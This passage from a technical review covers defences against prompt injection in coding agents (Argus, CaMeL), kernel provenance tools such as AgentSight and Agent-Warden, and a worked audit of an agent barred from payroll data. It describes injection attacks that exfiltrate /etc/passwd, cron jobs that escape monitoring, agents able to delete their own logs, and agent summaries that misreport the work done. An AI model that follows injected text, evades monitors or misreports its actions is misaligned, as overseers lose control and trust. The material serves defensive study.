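An attack counts as defended if it leaves no trace, whether Argus stopped it or the model simply ignored the injected text. Claude Opus 4.7's 100% is therefore mostly the model's own doing. Counting successful attacks with and without Argus gives a fairer picture:

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus (of 111) | With Argus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
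| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 49 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 31 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 41 | 35% |
| All four | 242 | 121 | 50% |

Argus stopped half of the attacks that fooled the model. The choice of model made a bigger difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 102 attacks without Argus and GPT-5.1 resisted 62 with it.

Newer models may need less protection from attacks like these. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried 949 injected tasks on GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn that this doesn't show general immunity, because testing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a model would handle an attacker who adapts. *INFUSE* (2026) cites a study in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested.

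### The attacks that got through

The results differ enormously by type of attack. These are the totals for all four models:

| Where the attack came from, or its target | Attempts | Successful without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command instructions, credentials and build logs | 180 | 78 | 10 |
| Files, web pages and search results | 180 | 135 | 88 |
| The user's own request | 60 | 18 | 14 |
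| Argus's rules about connections | 24 | 11 | 9 |

Attacks in the first row tend to start unusual programs or contact suspicious destinations. Those in the second row use file reads, searches and web requests, which are routine for agents. According to the paper, the fixed layers therefore have less evidence of an attack, so more depends on the auditor.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Argus should hold any connection to a host that nobody has approved, so if one went through, the auditor must have allowed it. Other attacks may have used operations that Argus never holds. For instance, some only leave a marker file, which an agent can write in its working directory without any check. The paper doesn't report how many successful attacks were of each kind, so it's hard to know whether a better auditor would fix the problem.

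Argus did especially poorly with GLM-5.2 on web pages, where it missed 12 of the 15 attacks and raised an alert in all five benign scenarios, so an alert there was no indication of an attack. With GPT-5.1, the same five benign scenarios produced no alerts. The auditor and settings were identical, so the difference must come from how each agent worked. GPT-5.1 had no false alarms in any of the 43 benign scenarios, but with so few scenarios, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

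Argus trusts the user, so it isn't designed to stop attacks in the user's own request. Against GPT-5.1, 14 of these 15 attacks succeeded, while the other models mostly refused them on their own. Anthropic's phishing exercise involved the same kind of attack, in which an employee pasted in a prompt that sent out AWS credentials. If the prompt named the destination, Argus would treat that as permission from the user.

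### Comparison with CaMeL and prompt-level defences

The researchers also tested other defences on GPT-5.1, the most easily fooled of the four models:

| Defence | Attacks defended | Benign scenarios with an alert | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | Not applicable | 98.4% |
| Markers around tool output | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| An instruction to ignore commands in tool output | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
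| DataSentinel, a classifier that screens documents | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |

Asking the model to be careful did almost nothing. CaMeL, the only close competitor, changes how the agent works. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that one language model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program that sets out every tool call. A second model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call tools. Injected text can affect which branch of the program runs, but can't add steps.

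This guarantee is strong, but it poorly suits tasks like "fix the failing test", because CaMeL has to write its plan before anyone has read the error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that having to plan this early caused most of CaMeL's task failures. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

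Argus's lead over CaMeL is much less certain in security than in utility. Argus defended 77 of 126 scenarios and CaMeL defended 69, a gap that chance could easily explain. Fifteen of Argus's 77 come from the group of attacks on the monitor, a component CaMeL doesn't have. Without that group, Argus defended 62 of 111. The paper doesn't break down CaMeL's total, so its count without the group could be anywhere from 54 to 69, and CaMeL could be ahead.

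CaMeL did far better in Peters-Gill and colleagues' own security tests, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% without it. The agents in those tests had well-defined tools, such as one for sending email. In ORBIT the tool is a shell, and it's hard to tell from a plan to run a script what the script will do. ORBIT also puts some attacks in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, as Argus does. Kashyap and colleagues don't explain how they adapted CaMeL to a shell, so CaMeL's 54.8% is weak evidence about agents that use email or banking tools. For agents that write and run code, Argus looks more practical than CaMeL.

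### The missing figure for delay

The paper describes Argus's overhead as "operationally invisible", but the only timing it reports is the 21.2 milliseconds needed to attach the monitoring at the start of a session. It doesn't report how long a held operation waits or how often a typical task has to wait.

AgentBouncer gives a rough idea of the delay to expect. Its language model took 3.3 seconds per verdict and made 7.8 verdicts per task, which helped lengthen the average task from 60 to 108 seconds, even though fixed rules and stored decisions settled 99.97% of the checks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also leaves the hardest decisions to a language model, measured 1.2 seconds per verdict on its own hardware.

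Argus may often need the auditor's verdict. Many tools, including "sed -i", the usual command for editing a file in place, save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. Argus treats that as deleting the original. A request to "fix" something doesn't give permission to delete, so under the paper's rules, an ordinary edit to an existing source file might have to wait for the auditor. Taint adds more cases because it spreads through the harness, as it does in ActPlane. Once the agent has printed a password from .env while debugging, each new connection to pypi.org needs the auditor's approval. The harness's requests to its own model might need approval too, because the paper describes no exception for them.

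### Which agents Argus can read

Argus can copy the model traffic only if the harness uses OpenSSL or a compatible encryption library. Programs written in Go and Rust often have their encryption built in, which leaves no library function for Argus to attach to. For these programs, Argus takes the request directly from the command line, the terminal or the configured socket. Enforcement still works, but Argus cannot confirm that the text it read was what the model received.

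A bigger difficulty for many companies is that their users don't type into a terminal on the agent's machine. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, for example, the user's request may never reach the customer's machine in a form that Argus accepts. Argus would then hold every network connection and outside change until its time limit ran out, then treat them all as violations. The customer would have to build a separate, trustworthy channel to deliver each request to the machine.

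Argus also follows only a single process tree. If one agent reads a secret and passes it through a message queue to a separately running agent that uploads it, Argus cannot link the upload to the read.

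## How Agent-Warden and AgentSight record what an agent did

Linking actions across process trees is difficult for people investigating an incident, as it is for Argus. A more basic problem is that the log they are most likely to have comes from the agent's own software.

### What the agent's own log leaves out

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists what a modern harness logs, including the prompts, the model's chain of thought and replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Like AgentCore's command log, this log would not list the files that cleanup.py deleted unless the script printed their names.

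The command in the log may also differ from the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on developers' Windows machines. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, for example by truncating a long argument. When it altered backslashes, 80.7% of the calls did the wrong thing without reporting an error. These faults come from the Windows version of Bash, so a Linux server shouldn't have them. But all ten harnesses in the study altered some calls.

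The summary an agent writes at the end of a task contains far less. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the tool-call logs of real coding sessions and found that the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are reasonable, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. The study also matched each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" counted as a single edit. It's more worrying that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the work.

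Claude Code's transcripts are plaintext files in the user's home directory, and Anthropic says the software deletes them after 30 days by default. An agent that runs under the same user ID may be able to edit them before then.

### AgentSight: matching prompts with system calls

AgentSight, from August 2025, links the prompts sent to a model with what the machine then did. Like Argus, it uses eBPF probes to copy the unencrypted model traffic. Other probes report when programs start, open files or make connections, and a filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

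A program in user space then matches each model reply with the events it probably caused. It uses the process tree, timing (an event should follow the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and the system call. A second language model checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

*AgentSight* describes three trials. In one, a README file directed a coding agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to send /etc/passwd to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. In another trial, it identified an agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. The third involved six coding agents that delayed each other by locking the same files.

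These demonstrations don't show how often the second model would raise a false alarm about ordinary work. Over three runs of each task, the overhead averaged 3.4% for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The advertised figure of "less than 3%" is the average across the three tasks. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later measured 1.7% to 4.5% on similar tasks, so the original estimate was about right.

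Bao and colleagues also identified an important gap in AgentSight, which can miss commands that an agent schedules for later. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to install a cron job, so that every hour the system's scheduler runs a command that connects to the attacker's machine. AgentSight's filter would discard the event because the new shell is not a descendant of the agent and the model's reply is an hour old.

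Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, gives each new prompt a number and attaches it to the resulting processes, files and connections. In a test of the cron attack, the script file kept its number and the shell picked up that number from the file, so the researchers could trace the connection back to the prompt. The tracking increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would miss the attack, and they leave a direct comparison to future work.

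AgentSight has since become a general monitoring tool. According to its current documentation, it can also read the session files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini write. It falls back on these files when it has no eBPF privileges or, after a warning, when it finds no saved recording. This is convenient for a developer, but an auditor who receives an AgentSight report should ask where the data came from, because a report based on session files has the same weaknesses as the agent's own log.

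### How Agent-Warden follows files and processes

A tool-call log lists events and their times but not the dependencies between them, as *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out. A provenance graph adds those dependencies. In the graphs described here, nodes are processes and files, and an arrow from one node to another means the first may have influenced the second.

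Agent-Warden, from September 2026, builds such a graph in order to follow an agent's influence into processes that the agent did not start. It ignores prompts altogether. It begins by putting a mark on the agent's process, then spreads the mark by four rules:

| Event | What receives the mark |
|---|---|
| A marked process starts another | The new process |
| A marked process writes to a file | The file |
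| An unmarked process reads a marked file | The process |
| A marked process exits | Its parent |

The mark is a single bit. If an event carries influence from u to v, the update is:

`mark(v) = mark(v) OR mark(u)`

Later events therefore never remove the mark from a process or file. Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark either, because Agent-Warden, like Argus, identifies files by inode. One version keeps process marks in a table indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels. The other attaches them to the kernel's record of each process, so the kernel deletes them when the process ends.

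The hooks for reading, writing and renaming run as the kernel finishes the operation, and Agent-Warden ignores operations that failed. This suits a graph of influence, since a file the agent failed to read can't have influenced it. But a company that wants to know what an agent tried to read needs another log.

For each relevant event, the kernel code adds an arrow, called a causal edge, to a fixed-size queue called a ring buffer. A program in user space empties the queue and assembles the graph while the agent continues working.

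### One graph, from the agent to a log file

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a chain that leaves the agent's process tree. The agent's script writes a temporary file and renames it. A separate monitoring script on the same machine then reads the file, using a child process, and the result ends up in a log:

| Event | Edge | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (process 1001) starts agent_task.sh (1002) | 1001 → 1002 | agent_task.sh |
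| The script writes intermediate_config.tmp | 1002 → the file | The file |
| The script starts mv (1003) | 1002 → 1003 | mv |
| mv renames the file to target_cpuinfo | A rename edge | Nothing, as the file keeps its mark |
| cat (1004), a child of file_monitor.sh (1005), reads target_cpuinfo | The file → 1004 | cat |
| cat exits | 1004 → 1005 | file_monitor.sh |
| The monitor's output goes into monitor.log | The writing process → monitor.log | monitor.log |

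An investigator who starts at monitor.log can follow the edges back through the monitor, cat, target_cpuinfo and agent_task.sh to the agent. Langfuse, which records traces from inside the agent's application, did not record the last three steps because nobody had added its tracing code to the monitor.

This chain starts with something the agent wrote. Investigators will often care more about what the agent read, such as a customer list that an employee created. None of the four rules covers this read, because the file has no mark and the agent already has one. Cui and colleagues list successful file reads among the events that Agent-Warden records, but their example doesn't include a marked agent reading an unmarked file. A customer should test this case before relying on the graph to show which data an agent opened.

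### What the experiments measured

The researchers ran this chain 30 times with each version of Agent-Warden on each of two machines, 120 runs in all, and checked every graph by hand. Every graph contained all the expected edges. This is good evidence that the rules work on this chain, but every run used the same script. The published checks don't count false edges, and the paper gives no figure for lost events.

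In the same evaluation, a separate service read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished, and Agent-Warden still linked the read to the agent. Over longer gaps, the mark is more likely to be lost because file marks exist only in memory. They disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards its record of the file to free up memory. A script that a cron job first runs next month might therefore no longer have its mark.

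The overhead test ran 1,000 cycles, each of which started a process, ran a command, read and wrote a file, and renamed the file. On an AMD machine, the two versions added 0.2% and 1.1% to the running time, which is within normal variation between runs. Both added 3.5% on a slower ARM machine.

### Four properties of a record

A record of an agent's actions should be complete, attribute each action to the right agent, resist alteration and explain why the agent acted. The systems differ greatly on these:

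| Property | Harness log | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Tool calls | Programs, files and connections in the agent's process tree | Processes and ordinary files, but no network connections |
| Attribution | Tool calls only | Within the process tree and a short time window | Also through files, with some false links |
| Resistance to alteration | Weak | No protection described | No protection described |
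| Explanation of why | Prompts and replies | Prompts and replies, if it can capture them | None |

Agent-Warden's graph is incomplete because Agent-Warden does not track pipes, sockets, memory-mapped files or io_uring, the queueing interface that OpenShell blocks. For example, if the agent uploads a file to an attacker's server, the graph will not contain the upload.

Events can also be lost when a program produces them faster than the monitor can collect them. *WOOTdroid* (2026) describes a common tracing system in which new events silently overwrite old ones when this happens. AgentSight and Agent-Warden both pass events through ring buffers, and neither paper reports how many events are lost.

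Results from other systems suggest that the losses could be serious. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that build provenance graphs, and they lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. A fifth system, eAudit, which only writes out a raw stream of events, lost none. The tests were extreme, with bursts such as 50,000 new processes. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to what a coding agent might do. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found that the logging system QuickLog2 lost 31% of its records during this task, while eAudit again lost none.

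A lost edge would be especially confusing in Agent-Warden because the mark stays in the kernel. The file monitor.log could still be marked as influenced by an agent while the graph contained no path to any agent. Customers can measure losses as Houssel and colleagues did, by performing a known number of operations and counting how many appear in the record.

Events that do arrive may contain the wrong file name. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take a pointer to the program's own memory. If a monitor copies a file name at the start of such a call, the program can change the name before the kernel reads it. The same race keeps seccomp from filtering by path. AgentSight is probably vulnerable because it places probes on system calls such as openat2. A monitor that uses LSM hooks is much less vulnerable.

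**Attribution.** Agent-Warden handles the cron case better than AgentSight, as long as the mark survives. It may do worse when several agents share a machine. The agents already have marks, and the reading rule applies only to unmarked processes, so the graph might not connect an agent that reads a file to the agent that wrote it.

**Resistance to alteration.** *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change a record unnoticed. The second level uses append-only logs. At the third, each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing a record breaks the chain. The highest level uses digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the machine that produced the log.

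By default, AgentSight saves its recordings in the current directory, which may well be the agent's project folder. An agent with write access to that folder could probably delete the recording of what it did, even if root owned the file.

Zhao and colleagues' eBPF system, Nitro, goes further by making tampering detectable. It computes a cryptographic tag inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs, then replaces the key it used. An attacker who gains root a moment later can delete the record but can't produce a matching tag without the old key. An auditor who holds the original key on another machine will therefore detect the change. Nitro lost at most 2.2% of records in its stress tests. It doesn't attribute events to agents, so it would have to be combined with a system that does.

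Only the harness log and AgentSight contain the conversation, which can help explain why the agent acted. In the README attack, the captured traffic would include the hidden instruction and then the model's command to send the file. That is about as close to an explanation as a log can get, although it doesn't prove that the instruction caused the command. The second model's verdict is an opinion about this evidence and shouldn't be treated as additional evidence.

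AgentSight can capture the agent's conversation with the model only where the harness talks to the model, so it could not capture it on a customer's machine that runs Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes. Agent-Warden's graph is the same whether the user or a malicious web page asked for a change. Cui and colleagues suggest matching the graph with application logs in future, which seems the natural way to combine the two kinds of record.

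### What it costs to keep these records

Kernel records grow quickly. In Houssel and colleagues' test of 50,000 short programs, eAudit produced 4.1 million edges, or about 80 per program. The remedy with the least overhead is to attach the monitor to the agent's container, so that it runs only for that container. For the process workload, this cut the overhead to 0.45%, compared with 1.66% for recording everything and filtering it later. But the monitor would then miss a scheduler or monitoring script outside the container, which Agent-Warden is designed to catch.

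Another option is to discard duplicates. A variant of Nitro drops an event if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second, which reduced its overhead by a further 34% on average. Someone reading the log then can't tell whether an agent read a file once in that second or 500 times.

Records that explain an agent's actions are also the most sensitive. When an agent sends the contents of a customer's file to the model, AgentSight's recording includes that data. It can also include request headers, where harnesses commonly put their API keys. *AgentSight*'s documentation tells users to treat the recordings as sensitive. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* gives a similar warning about the tool inputs that Cowork can export, and advises administrators to plan who may access them and for how long.

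Agent-Warden's graph needs only the identities of processes and files, so it is much safer to keep than prompts, though a file name like redundancies.xlsx can still reveal sensitive information. A company could reasonably keep the graph for a year and the prompts for a few weeks.

The graph's weakness is that it contains false links, for the same reason that ActPlane over-taints. If a harness reads 200 files and then writes one report, all 200 are possible sources. Agent-Warden's rule about exiting processes adds more false links. Once file_monitor.sh has received the mark from cat, everything it writes until it restarts will appear to come from the agent, including logs about unrelated files.

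Cui and colleagues accept such false links to avoid losing track of short-lived processes. They also mention a rare case in which a process outlives its parent and Linux assigns it a new one, often systemd, the program that starts most of a machine's services. When the process exits, the rule may mark systemd. Taken literally, the rules would then mark every service that systemd starts, so a link to the agent would be very weak evidence that the agent was involved.

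AgentLoupe limits the problem by assigning a new number at each independent prompt and separately recording a link to the old number. Files from last week's task therefore don't automatically become part of today's. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how many false links remain or how many real links this removes.

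## A worked audit of an agent barred from payroll data

A provenance graph helps an investigator find out what an agent did, but an auditor may have to judge a claim about what the agent could not have done, which is harder.

In this hypothetical case, an online retailer has a refund agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The agent runs in containers on 400 nodes in the retailer's own cloud account. A finance job that calculates staff pay runs on the same nodes and keeps its files in /srv/payroll, a shared directory. A BPF-LSM program denies the agent's processes access to that directory.

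The retailer claims that from 1 April to 30 September 2026 the refund agent could not read payroll data. An auditor starts checking this on 2 November.

### "Did not" and "could not"

Red Hat writes that banks and telecommunications companies have to show auditors that an agent "could not have accessed" a particular resource, not just that it probably didn't. Showing that access was impossible takes different evidence from showing that it was unlikely.

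To show that the agent did not read payroll data, the retailer needs a complete record of the agent's reads that includes no payroll data. An agent that had full access but never used it would pass this test. To show that the agent could not read the data, the retailer must show that any attempt would have failed, at any time in the six months, on any node where the agent ran, and by any route. A log with no successful reads of payroll data can't prove this, although a single successful read would disprove it.

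A log with no denied reads of /srv/payroll is no better, because the agent may never have tried to read that path, or the rule may never have been in place.

"Could not" also holds only if neither the kernel nor the rest of the trusted computing base had a flaw that could have let the agent through. Auditors are used to such conditions. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023), from the American accountants' institute, refers to controls that give "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

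### A rule on paper and a rule in force

For such audits, AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) separates the design of a control from its operation, referring to "the suitability of the design and operating effectiveness of controls". The design is suitable here if the rule, once loaded, would stop the agent from opening files in /srv/payroll. The auditor can probably settle that in an afternoon by reading the rule and trying it. In November, the auditor will find it much harder to establish whether the rule was operating on every node on 14 July.

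The criteria are the basis for SOC 2, a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. According to a summary from the US Department of Labor (2022), a Type 2 report includes a description of the system as it was "designed and implemented throughout the specified period".

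The company and its auditor choose the length of the period. For example, the travel company ATPI's Type 2 report covers 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025 (ATPI, 2025). A three-month report could not support the retailer's claim, however thorough the testing.

### Evidence from the nodes

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's list of machines, and the cluster's record of where the agent ran | Which nodes matter | A security tool's own list would omit nodes that lack the tool |
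| Signed policy versions | Which rule the company approved | An old, weaker version also has a valid signature |
| Kernel settings | Whether a node could enforce the rule | Someone may have changed them since |
| The eBPF programs and tables in the kernel | Whether the rule was loaded and set to block | The program may be right and its list of directories empty |
| Denial tests | Whether the kernel refused a real attempt | Ordinary file permissions may have caused the refusal |
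| Change approvals | Who allowed each change to the rule | The approver may have been a program |
| Counts of lost events | How complete the log is | A low average can hide heavy losses at busy moments |

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes a reference design in which a service signs each policy and a verifier checks the signature before the policy takes effect. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved this exact text. It doesn't show that a node loaded the policy, or that the compiled rule matches the text, which is the problem BPFence works on.

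Suppose the policy from March did not cover /srv/payroll. Its signature would still be valid in June, so anyone who could install an old policy could remove the protection without forging one. Nodes should record each policy's version number and refuse an older version unless someone authorises the rollback. NVIDIA lists rollback as something a signed-policy system has to define.

On each node, the auditor first checks that BPF is among the active security modules and that the agent runs without administrator privileges. The auditor then compares the loaded eBPF program's tag, a short fingerprint that Linux computes from the program's instructions, with the tag of a program compiled from the signed policy. But tools often keep the list of forbidden directories in a separate map, which the tag does not cover. The auditor therefore needs to check the map's contents too, because a node could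 run the right program with an empty list.

The rule also has to be in blocking mode. KubeArmor's "Audit" rules, OpenShell's audit mode and ActPlane's "notify" would all have recorded the agent reading the payroll data without stopping it.

### A test that runs every day

The best evidence that the policy is being enforced is a refusal the retailer triggers deliberately. Suppose the retailer puts a file of invented salaries in /srv/payroll and sets ordinary file permissions that would let the agent's user ID read it. Each day, on each node, a small test program runs under that user ID in the agent's control group and tries to open the file.

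The file's permissions must allow the agent to read it, because the kernel checks them before it calls a security module. If they barred the agent too, the test read would be refused even on a node with no rule. A second program, outside the agent's control group, must also read the same file successfully. Otherwise, a fault in the shared directory could be mistaken for a working rule.

Over 183 days, 400 nodes should produce 73,200 results. The test program reports its own result, and the auditor compares it with the central log:

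| Test result | Event in the central log? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Yes | The rule and the log both worked |
| Refused | No | The rule worked, but the log lost the event |
| File opened | Yes | The rule was in log-only mode |
| File opened | No | The rule was missing |
| No result | Either | The test failed to run or to report |

If 60 refusals are missing from the log, the loss rate is about 0.08%. That would be reassuring if the test ran when the nodes were busy, but a test at three in the morning would reveal little about losses during the day, when the agent was handling complaints. The monitor's count of dropped events should cover those hours.

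A daily test also leaves almost 24 hours in which someone could remove the rule and put it back. Linux's audit system can record when a program is loaded into or unloaded from the kernel, and those records cover most of this gap. On a new node, an agent could also start before the rule loads. The retailer can prevent this by keeping agents off each node until it passes its first test.

### Approvals, including automatic ones

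For every policy change, the auditor wants the request, the approval, the signed version and the time that version reached the nodes. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* reproduces the relevant SOC 2 guidance: "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation." The guidance does not specify that a person has to approve the changes.

This matters for tools like OpenShell that can approve some rules automatically. According to Red Hat, the event for each automatic approval contains "auto=true", so the auditor can at least list these approvals. Automatic approval seems acceptable if a named person approved the conditions for it and the auditor tests those conditions. The auditor should still read each automatic change that gave the refund agent a new network destination, because file rules don't control what it can fetch over the network.

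### Six nodes out of 400

Suppose an engineer added six nodes with extra memory in June, using an old machine image in which BPF-LSM was switched off. The other 394 nodes have it switched on. The auditor picks 25 of the 400 at random and checks them thoroughly.

For the sample to miss all six, each of them has to be among the 375 nodes that the auditor didn't pick. The chance for the first is 375 in 400. If the auditor missed that one, the chance for the second is 374 in 399, and so on:

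```
375   374   373   372   371   370
--- × --- × --- × --- × --- × --- ≈ 0.677
400   399   398   397   396   395
```

The auditor therefore has about a 68% chance of finding nothing wrong. If only one node were faulty instead of six, the chance would be almost 94%. The auditor would need to check 157 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. A clean sample of 25 is weak evidence about the whole fleet, since even with 43 faulty nodes, about one sample in twenty would miss them all.

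Sampling makes sense when each check takes a person's time, as when an auditor reads change requests. Here, a script can read the tag, map and settings on all 400 nodes in minutes. Checking every node also matters because a single bad one is enough for the agent to read the payroll. Six bad nodes out of 400 is only 1.5%, which would be tolerable for late approvals but not for a claim that the agent could never read that data.

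A fixed sample size may be a problem for the auditor too. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, some firms use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in their SOC 2 work for different clients. If a firm does this because it ignored each client's particular risks, its work doesn't meet professional standards.

Checking every node in November would not be enough either. If the retailer replaced its nodes at least every 21 days, as AWS does in EKS Auto Mode, it would have used at least nine machines in each of the 400 places, or 3,600 in all, and all of them would be gone by the time the auditor arrived. The auditor can check them only through records the retailer collected while they were running, and has to compare those records with the cloud provider's list of machines. The six nodes with the old image may also have lacked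 the test program, in which case their results would be missing rather than recorded as failures.

If the cluster's records show that the refund agent never ran on the six nodes, the claim still holds. If the agent ran on one of them for four days in June, it could have read the directory on those days unless file permissions or something else prevented it. The retailer could then use its logs to argue that the agent did not read the files, which is a weaker claim.

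### The payroll files are also in cloud storage

Now suppose all the nodes pass and the auditor asks the finance team where the files in /srv/payroll come from. The finance job downloads them each month from a bucket in S3. The refund agent's network rules also allow it to connect to S3, because customers upload photos of damaged goods there.

If the agent requests june-salaries.csv from S3, the kernel handles only an encrypted connection. The rule runs when a program opens a file in /srv/payroll, so this request doesn't trigger it. A request for a photo of a broken lamp would look much the same, because different buckets can share an IP address. The bucket's name sometimes appears unencrypted when a program looks up that address, but S3 also accepts requests that include the name only in the encrypted data.

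The retailer's 73,200 tests cannot establish its claim, because the claim is about payroll data and the tests cover only one directory. Every test could pass even if the agent had permission to download every salary in the company.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can close part of the gap because it can read the bucket name in each request. The auditor would then need separate evidence of the proxy's rules, mode and log.

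The cloud account holds more direct evidence. To establish what the agent's role could do in S3 throughout the six months, the auditor needs every version of the role's permissions and of the bucket's policy from that period. The agent may also have been able to obtain other roles. If the finance job used the node's credentials, and the agent could reach the metadata service that supplies them, the agent could have read whatever the finance job could.

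A bucket policy that denies access to everyone except the finance job's role would be especially good evidence, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides permissions granted elsewhere. The retailer can test it the same way it tests the directory, by using the agent's credentials to request a file of invented salaries and checking that S3 denies the request.

An auditor can use the agent's permissions to check what it could do, but needs the provider's access log to check what it did. CloudTrail records changes to permissions by default, but it records reads of individual S3 objects only if the customer turns on an extra setting. A retailer that hadn't turned it on by April can't recover April's records in November.

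Further copies may exist in backups, in a data warehouse or in a spreadsheet that someone emailed to a manager. Only the finance team can say where they are, and the auditor would have to test each route to them. Most auditors would probably suggest a narrower claim that the retailer can support with evidence: the agent could not open files in /srv/payroll on any node where it ran, or fetch objects from the payroll bucket with any credentials it could obtain.

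### Keeping the logs

If the retailer deletes its logs after six months, the auditor who arrives on 2 November will find none from before 2 May, so a six-month claim that includes April will have no logs to support it for that month. Keeping the logs for a year would leave time for the audit and for questions afterwards.

Replacing a node also destroys any log stored on it. NVIDIA recommends rebuilding machines from a fresh image to remove anything an attacker left behind, so each node has to send its events elsewhere as they happen. A retention policy doesn't guarantee that a company has the logs. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't show that they cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

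The logs should go to a separate cloud account that the people who run the agent can't administer. In S3's compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete or overwrite a stored version until its retention period ends. Chaining the records together with fingerprints gives only limited protection, because an administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint. The retailer can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the auditor, every day.

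These measures don't ensure that the records are true. Someone with root on a node could send a made-up refusal to the log, and protected storage would preserve it for a year.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's catalogue

Three sets of requirements are likely to come up in such an audit. SOC 2 is one. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for US federal agencies that other organisations also use. The table gives the closest matches to the retailer's evidence:

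| Evidence | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of nodes, agents and payroll copies | CC6.1 | A.5.9 | CM-8 |
| Kernel rule and cloud permissions | CC6.1 | A.8.3 | AC-3 |
| Approved versions and settings | CC8.1 | A.8.9 | CM-6 |
| Change approvals | CC8.1 | A.8.32 | CM-3 |
| Denial tests | CC4.1 | Clause 9.1 | CA-2 |
| Logs, loss counts and protected storage | CC7.2 | A.8.15 | AU-5, AU-9 and AU-11 |

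Such tables depend on judgment. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* compares AICPA's mapping between SOC 2 and SP 800-53 with one that Open Security Architecture made using AI models. AICPA's mapping lists 385 related pairs, only 135 of which appear in the other. An auditor can use an entry in the table to see where evidence belongs, but not to decide whether there is enough of it.

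All three leave the choice of mechanism to the organisation. The AICPA calls its criteria "outcome-based", and they measure controls against objectives set by management. According to Dispel's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, CC6.1 covers an inventory of information assets and restrictions on who can reach them. A company could satisfy that with cloud permissions and no kernel rule. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system and doesn't certify that a particular agent could not read a particular file. The organisation selects the controls for that system and justifies the ones it leaves out.

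None of these texts requires kernel-level enforcement, signed eBPF policies, a check of every node, or proof that an action was impossible. The retailer set itself that last standard when it wrote "could not".

CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and that KPMG expects the new version to cover technologies such as AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA has also teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents.

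NIST plans "overlays", which adapt its control catalogue to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. It gave the work its current title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October 2026, after a September executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The only overlay text available so far is an outline for predictive AI, so auditors don't yet have an agent overlay to apply.

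### Red Hat's reading of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. Red Hat writes that the article requires "full human oversight and traceability", but "full" exaggerates the requirement, and the article mentions neither logs nor traceability.

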